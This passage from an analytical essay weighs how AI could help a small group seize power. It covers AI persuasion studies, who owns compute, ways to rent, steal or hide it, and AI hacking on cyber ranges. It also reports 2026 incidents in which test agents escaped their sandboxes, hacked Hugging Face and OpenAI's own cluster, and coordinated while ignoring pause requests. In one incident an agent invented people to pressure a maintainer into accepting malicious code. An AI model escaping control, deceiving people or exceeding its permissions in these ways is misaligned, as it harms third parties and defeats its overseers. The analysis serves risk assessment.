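In the same experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Earlier in 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring, with personal information adding less than half a point to the model's persuasive effect. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

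Two of their results bear on who could build such a persuader. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. Adding a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. An actor with little computing power could therefore come close to the leading companies, though building the selecting model took 56,283 earlier conversations with real people. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate.

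Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the candidate the AI argued for by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Massachusetts, the effect reached double digits for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with several language models around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The difference between the candidates and the ballot measure fits Kalla and Broockman's results, because party loyalty helps voters resist persuasion about candidates but gives them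 no guidance on ballot measures.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against skilled people, which neither of the projects above did. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, British participants discussed one of ten policies by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

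| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

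The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the experimenters made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the quantity of argument it can give people to read. It might have little advantage in a speech or a telephone call, where no one can take in words faster than a person can say them.

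In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 6.6 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. So the AI could also get people to act, although donating a few pence differs greatly from voting, and even more from an officer deciding to disobey.

### The price of one point

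Only one of these teams has estimated the cost of its results in money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people. They compared chatbots (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with a video of a teacher and real campaign advertisements, using an unrelated video as the control. The chatbots did about as well as the persuasive videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by around 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks.

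The researchers then measured the cost of recruiting people for conversations. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements, which produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including computing. If one conversation in twenty lastingly changes a person's mind, that is $74 per persuaded voter. This fell to $53 when they offered people $1 to take part, and to $48 when they recruited on Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for non-skippable YouTube advertisements.

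In an election with 30 million voters, shifting one percentage point of the vote means persuading 300,000 people. If they all switch from the rival, the margin changes by two points.

| Method | Cost per persuaded voter | Cost of 300,000 | Estimated reach in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $48 | $14.4 million | 5,500 votes |
| Chatbot, advertisement with $1 payment | $53 | $15.9 million | 57,000 votes |
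| Chatbot, advertisement without payment | $74 | $22.2 million | – |
| YouTube advertisements | $100 | $30 million | 21,000 votes a month |

Thirty million dollars is about what Montesinos would have paid Peru's television channels over ten months at his top rate. But the last column of the table shows that none of these methods could win 300,000 votes at the listed price. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting convert, a chatbot needs 6 million conversations, or one for every five voters. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people who saw the paid Meta advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. If all 30 million voters saw the advertisement, it would win about 13,000 votes, or 0.04 of a percentage point. The YouTube figure requires 600 million showings, twenty for each voter, and assumes that the twentieth showing works as well as the first.

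The comparison between the two methods also favours chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, for advertisements and assumed no loss for chatbots. With the median answer for both, advertisements cost about $7 per persuaded voter and chatbots $340 to $530, so the single point costs about $2 million by advertisement and $100 million to $160 million by chatbot. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so chatbots should lose less of their effect than this calculation assumes.

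These prices are also based on changes in people's opinions on policies. For a choice between candidates of rival parties, Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero would make the price of a vote infinite. Still, $160 million is only 0.008 per cent of output in a $2 trillion economy. If small groups fail to win elections through persuasion, it is because they are limited by the number of people willing to listen rather than by money.

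### Why laboratory effects shrink

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 experiments, the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a survey, the voters most willing to spend that long discussing politics tend to have firm views already. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the study by Lin and colleagues also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how the effect would carry over to a real campaign.

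Each participant in these experiments heard from only one side, but in an election opponents respond. If both parties use equally good chatbots, most of the effect should cancel, as it does when two campaigns buy equal amounts of advertising. An opponent can also try to discredit the chatbot. When ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Disclosing that the speaker is an AI is a weaker defence, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a person or said it was an AI.

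Effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted its participants again that September, in most cases ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

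A persuader who needs votes on one day could cope with fading effects by talking to people in the last weeks before it, though rival campaigns are also most active then. A ruler who needs people's consent for years would have to keep talking to them. Researchers have mostly measured the effect of a single conversation, so it is unknown whether repeated conversations add up or lose their effect.

### Narrow margins and small audiences

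Small effects can decide a close election. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes. Had 39,000 of his voters there switched in the right proportions, he would have lost the presidency. At $100 each, those votes would have cost $3.9 million. In Romania, fewer than 3,000 votes separated third place from second, which qualified for the runoff. A campaign can also discourage the other side's supporters from voting, and *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* reports evidence of this effect. Each voter who stays home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as a voter who switches.

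These sums look better in hindsight than they should, because nobody knew beforehand which 39,000 people would matter, and rivals spend heavily in the same close states. If shared swings are 2.5 points, as in the earlier voting-bloc model, a party that expects exactly half the vote raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 66 per cent by gaining one point. A party that expects 45 per cent goes from about 2 per cent to 5 or 6. One point therefore helps a major party in a close race a lot but makes almost no difference to a fringe group, which would first have to become a major party. An elected government also remains subject to courts and later elections unless it wins enough seats to change the rules, as Fidesz did in 2010.

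A would-be ruler might try to persuade officials instead of voters. Montesinos needed ten members of Congress, and thirteen loyal people were enough to control Hungary's key offices. For audiences this small, the cost of reaching each person hardly matters, and a persuader could spend months on every one of them. No experiment has tested persuasion on ministers, judges or colonels. The 2026 results give some reason to expect more resistance from them, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Officials also listen to colleagues they have known for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuasion by strangers. If Singh is right about coups, persuading an officer would mean changing his estimate of what other officers will do, and no experiment has tested whether a chatbot can do that.

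A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots each week, and that some of them ask about politics. They warn that developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost at five cents per conversation, so 6 million conversations would cost $300,000, a fiftieth of the lowest price in the table. The audience would be a borrowed asset, and control over the model's instructions would be a pivotal position.

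To move a full point this way, one voter in five would have to discuss the election with the company's chatbot and be as persuadable as a paid volunteer. Journalists and rival firms could also put the same questions to the model and publish the answers. Ordinary users would be much less likely to catch it. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

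## Measurements of who holds computing power

A company that biased its chatbot's answers would use compute that it owned or rented, as would anyone who used AI to plan a coup or break into a network. The fullest public figures on who holds compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. *Largest AI Data Center* gives its estimate that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and a chip that can do twice as many basic (8-bit) calculations per second counts as two H100-equivalents.

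### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

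The leading AI developers often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
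| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30 per cent of the world's stock. Companies used much of the rest to rank advertisements and posts, answer search queries or serve other cloud customers. Someone who captured a leading developer would therefore gain the use of several per cent of the world's compute. If the developer were OpenAI or Anthropic, that use would last only as long as the cloud companies kept supplying the compute.

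### American and Chinese shares

Estimates of how much compute each country has differ because researchers count different things.

| What the researchers counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
| Where chips sold since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10% |

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 systems. They also found that companies' share of the systems' computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Such a dataset can include only reported systems. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch's data, treat the Chinese figures as minimums because China discloses little about its computing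 infrastructure.

China's 5 per cent share in the second row leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8 per cent, close to the figure in the third row.

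That row comes from customs records and production data summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which makes their export easier to trace. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

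Counting AI computing hubs is even less informative, because they vary enormously in size. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University report that found 87 hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

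### How the estimates are made

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how it arrives at its ownership figures:

1. It works out how many chips of each type the makers have sold, mainly from their reported revenue.
2. It converts those chips into H100-equivalents.
3. It divides them among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. For a few owners it uses the capacity of known data centres.
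4. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then publishes the median and the range that covers 90 per cent of the results.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates the Nvidia figures as the most reliable, because Nvidia reports its revenue from compute and has disclosed shipments. It rates the figures for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least reliable. The median estimate for Google's own chips is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver a chip to a server assembler, so the totals include chips that will not be running for weeks or months.

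Epoch AI estimates how many chips OpenAI uses from the company's disclosed power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch assumes that OpenAI's suppliers bought roughly the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

Epoch's separate list of large data centres is only a partial check, because in March 2026 it covered 26 per cent of the world's AI compute and did not show where the rest was. Errors of this size could change the order of the leading developers, but they are far too small to overturn the finding that a few American companies own most of the chips.

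### AI spending as a share of world output

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In July 2026 Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune) and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE). That takes the total to around $750 billion, or 0.6 per cent of the $128 trillion that the IMF expects the world to produce in 2026.

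Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion in spending by the same four companies and Oracle, which also comes to 0.6 per cent. Some of the money pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, so spending on AI is somewhat lower.

Spending on this scale shows up in aggregate statistics. The four companies' increase over 2025 is more than a quarter of one per cent of world output, over twice the smallest change the IMF's published growth forecast can show. Someone who took over the finished data centres would add nothing to this spending, because the owners had already paid for them. The visible part of an AI takeover might therefore be a construction boom that everyone took for ordinary business.

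### How many copies the chips can run

Forethought's projection of millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 is so wide because it assumes AI as efficient as the human brain, and nobody knows how much computation the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. His main method gave estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

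An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If one H100-equivalent can run one brain-like worker, the stock of March 2026 could run 20 million of them. If the stock doubles every year, it will reach about 320 million H100-equivalents by March 2030. That would be enough for between 3 million and 32 billion workers, depending on where in Carlsmith's range the computation needed per worker falls.

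Doubling every year would be slower than the growth in 2025, when the stock tripled, according to Epoch AI. But the companies may struggle to sustain even that pace. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that chip production already limits how fast they can build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that capital spending by the five big owners was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

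The number of AI copies can also grow faster than the number of chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Epoch index of how many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) a chip can serve at once. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its basic computing power grew 2.6-fold. New chips had more memory and faster connections, which matter more for agents than raw speed.

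### A worked example with 100,000 copies

The share of the world's compute needed to run 100,000 copies of a present frontier model, day and night, depends on these assumptions:

1. The model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish the size of their best models, which may need far more compute.
2. A copy is one agent session in AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, as NVIDIA describes. A chip can serve other sessions while one waits for a tool to finish.
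3. The chips run nothing else and never break down.
4. The GB300, Nvidia's newer chip, counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and the older H200 counts as one. Each chip's share of the whole data centre's power is twice its own rating, which is 1.4 kilowatts for the GB300 and 0.7 for the H200.
5. The world has 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 runs 57.5 sessions at once on this benchmark and an H200 runs 1.4. By these results, which are Nvidia's own, the GB300 is 41 times as capable as the H200. Epoch's index puts the ratio at only eight, which would mean about 11 sessions per GB300. The last row of the table is for a closed model assumed to need ten times that much compute per session.

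| Case | Chips needed | Share of world compute | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, Nvidia's result | 1,740 | 0.02% | 5 megawatts |
| GB300, eight times an H200 | 8,930 | 0.11% | 25 megawatts |
| H200 | 71,400 | 0.35% | 100 megawatts |
| GB300, eight times an H200, model ten times as demanding | 89,300 | 1.1% | 250 megawatts |

The second row is the most reasonable central estimate, though it could be too low. When Epoch tested its index with Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. At that rate, the number of chips needed would double to about 18,000, or 0.2 per cent of the world's compute.

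The 8,930 chips would fill 124 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, they would cost $391 million a year, or 0.0003 per cent of world output. The system that Kokotajlo imagined in 2020 would cost about as much, at a million dollars a day, but would run one copy instead of 100,000.

Nobody knows whether 100,000 copies would be enough for a takeover. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 420,000 people on 40-hour weeks, but a large workforce alone does not give anyone control of a state. A few copies of a much better strategist might matter more, and they might cost far more to run. In Kokotajlo's scenario of an AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, $391 million pays for only four or five copies running all year. Running 100,000 would cost $8.8 trillion, nearly 7 per cent of world output. Estimates based on cheap present models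 are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a takeover by the first system able to carry one out.

### Owning, renting, hiding and shutting others out

Owning chips gives the firmest control, but acquiring them is slow and hard to do quietly. According to Epoch, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $50,000 each, the 8,930 GB300s in the central estimate would cost about $450 million, plus the cost of a building and a power connection. The buyer would also have to compete for scarce supplies with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

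Renting chips takes less money up front than buying them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, the largest site in late 2024, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the site's user. A tenant can do nearly everything with a chip that the owner can, until the owner ends the contract or the tenant can no longer pay the rent.

Someone who ran models unnoticed on other people's computers would not need to own or rent any. The central estimate of the compute needed is about 1.3 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An outsider would have to break in and stay undetected, and AI agents have already broken into companies' networks. But the known thefts of compute are much smaller. *LLMjacking* (2024), by the security company Sysdig, describes thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run other people's language models, which could cost a victim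 more than $46,000 a day. Running 100,000 copies would cost over a million dollars a day at the assumed rent.

An insider with authority over the chips has a better chance of hiding the work, because he could give it an innocent project name. Chip smuggling shows that people can hide compute from governments on a far larger scale. The median estimate of smuggled chips is about thirty times the amount in the central estimate, and the range around it is so wide that the authorities evidently do not know the true number. But the buyers of those chips paid willing suppliers, so they were not hiding anything from the chips' owners.

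Shutting others out of computing power requires controlling a far larger share of it. Google could cut off its own customers, but they could move their work to Microsoft or Amazon if those companies had spare capacity. Google has about a quarter of the world's compute and every other company has less, so no two companies hold half. To hold that much, a private plotter would need to control at least three of the largest owners at once.

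Governments are well placed to restrict companies' access to computing power. The five biggest owners are all under American jurisdiction, and American export controls already limit what Chinese companies can buy and make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Cutting off a company's supply of new chips would have a large effect within a year because sales are growing quickly. Epoch finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year provide 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold, so a company denied new chips for a year would have only 40 per cent of the compute it could otherwise expect.

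### Obstacles to capturing compute

Someone who steals a password gains the use of chips, but the chips stay in someone else's building, where the owner can unplug them and the police can find them. This matters most for the largest sites. If trends continue, Pilz and colleagues expect the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 to have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, and nobody could build a machine that size in secret.

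Electricity use can also reveal smaller operations. An electricity company would notice a supposedly empty warehouse drawing 25 megawatts, and could cut the supply. In a one-gigawatt data centre, the same load is 2.5 per cent of the total and could pass for an ordinary customer's.

Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so if someone uses thousands of them without paying, more machines will be in use than are being billed. While chips are scarce, customers and research teams waiting for them also have a reason to ask who is using them. These checks are weaker inside a company that runs its own models on its own chips, because no outside customer is paying and managers can reassign machines between projects.

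All these obstacles are strongest against outsiders, including an AI that has escaped its developer's control. A plotter who is chief executive of the company that owns the machines has the power to switch them off and can use it against everyone else. Epoch's datasets list the companies that hold the compute but not the people inside them who can redirect it, or how many others would have to agree. A chief executive also needs engineers to keep the machines running until AI can do their jobs, and those engineers could stall, as the officer who controlled Seoul's airspace did in 2024.

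## Tests and incidents of AI cyber access

An executive who commands a data centre can redirect its chips, but an outsider has to break in first. AI systems became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. How much this helps a would-be ruler depends on how far access to computer systems gives control of institutions. *Access* to a system lets someone read, change or switch off what is on it. *Control* of an institution is the power to keep deciding what it does, even when its staff or owners object.

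### Simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking skills of advanced models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. The range that AISI used in spring 2026 imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

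AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed.

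| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – |
| 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

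The run counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The older range was probably cheap to attack too. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At the price per token implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, 100 million would cost about $230. If a model succeeded three times in ten, each success would cost about $770 on average. These figures cover only the model's computing, not the work of choosing a target and gaining initial access to its network.

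AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need for them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. The estimate for the newest models is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of them.

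### What the ranges leave out

No human defenders were watching either range. On the 32-step range, a model started with network access and was not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to investigate an alert or disconnect an intruder, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The models only had to recover one administrator's password record.

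Other features of the tests understate what the models could do. AISI considers the results a lower bound and thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance would improve them. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. This gap matters most for a would-be ruler, because government ministries and banks employ such teams, and an intruder who wants lasting influence has to stay hidden from them for months.

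The same skills help defenders, who can repair the flaws they find before attackers do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded from public evidence that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its advantage in finding new flaws was less clear, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to help companies search their own code. Those companies and others recorded a far larger number of serious flaws that spring than in 2025. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, had gone on sale without causing a catastrophe.

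### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company that had defenders. OpenAI was testing several models' cyber skills, with some safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult tasks. While trying to find the answers, agents escaped their isolated test machines and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

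1. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May.
2. Their activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the notes, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.
3. By 8 July the agents were again exchanging messages and had regained internet access. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face passwords that people had exposed online.
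4. On 11 and 12 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gaining complete control of one. They took a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system.
5. From 13 to 19 July they worked their way into OpenAI's own network and became administrators of a research cluster.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In August 2026 METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents had cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the computing would have cost about $515,000 in total. OpenAI paid for all of it, so the agents spent no money of their own.

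Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then 55 days had passed since the agents first reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed messages and forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was.

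Hugging Face's users download models and data from it, so an intruder who could alter those files might have reached many other organisations. The agents were looking for test answers. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's investigator said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents already had a correct answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring also checked how they had found it. The incident is therefore a poor guide to what a model seeking power would do, since such a model would have more reason to hide and to keep its access.

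The agents cooperated without anyone telling them to, dividing up the work and sometimes waiting for one another's signal. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted a go-ahead and gave it six minutes. But their cooperation was far from disciplined, as some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked others' work.

The access to OpenAI's research cluster is more relevant to the worry that a takeover could need few resources, because a developer's computers can be a pivotal position. The cluster supported the virtual machines on which agents worked, and administrators could in principle have interfered with other tests. But OpenAI still owned the machines, and it stopped the runs and shut down, encrypted and restricted the model mainly responsible, so within days of the alarm the agents had lost everything they had gained. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical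 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so most of what is known about this last week comes from OpenAI.

### Other tests that reached outsiders

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published also ran on 15 systems. Such software can give an intruder a foothold, but a foothold on 15 machines does not give control of the organisations that own them, and the owners could clean or replace the machines once they found out.

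AISI had its own incident in the same week. It was testing seven models in 122 runs and had deliberately given them internet access. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th and stopped every run within an hour.

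If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the next version. He refused it, and a member of the public who suspected the file opened it only on an isolated machine. AISI found no harm, but admits that in several cases it was narrowly avoided because people were alert. The agent tried to deceive a stranger in writing, which is closer to what Montesinos did than most hacking is, but it failed with a volunteer who had much less to lose than a judge or a minister.

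### Attacks on governments

Criminals and states also use AI in cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and had no abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on Canada's government and the European Commission.

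On the evening of 26 November, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution, and some were still offline four days later. According to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. The government had not said who was responsible or which tools they used, so his statement is an early judgement.

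Someone who could change the department's payment records might cut off or divert the incomes of millions of people. It is unknown whether the attackers came near those records. Payments continued as normal, the department found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, and 600 extra staff answered telephones in place of the websites. Ministers and officials still decided who was entitled to a pension. If an attacker had altered the payments, pensioners would have complained within days, and the Treasury could have sent the money another way.

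### Billions in damage without control

NotPetya, malicious software released in June 2017, shows that a cyberattack can do great damage while giving the attackers little control. Russian military intelligence officers hid it in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, and victims who paid could not recover their files. American prosecutors later charged six officers over this and other attacks.

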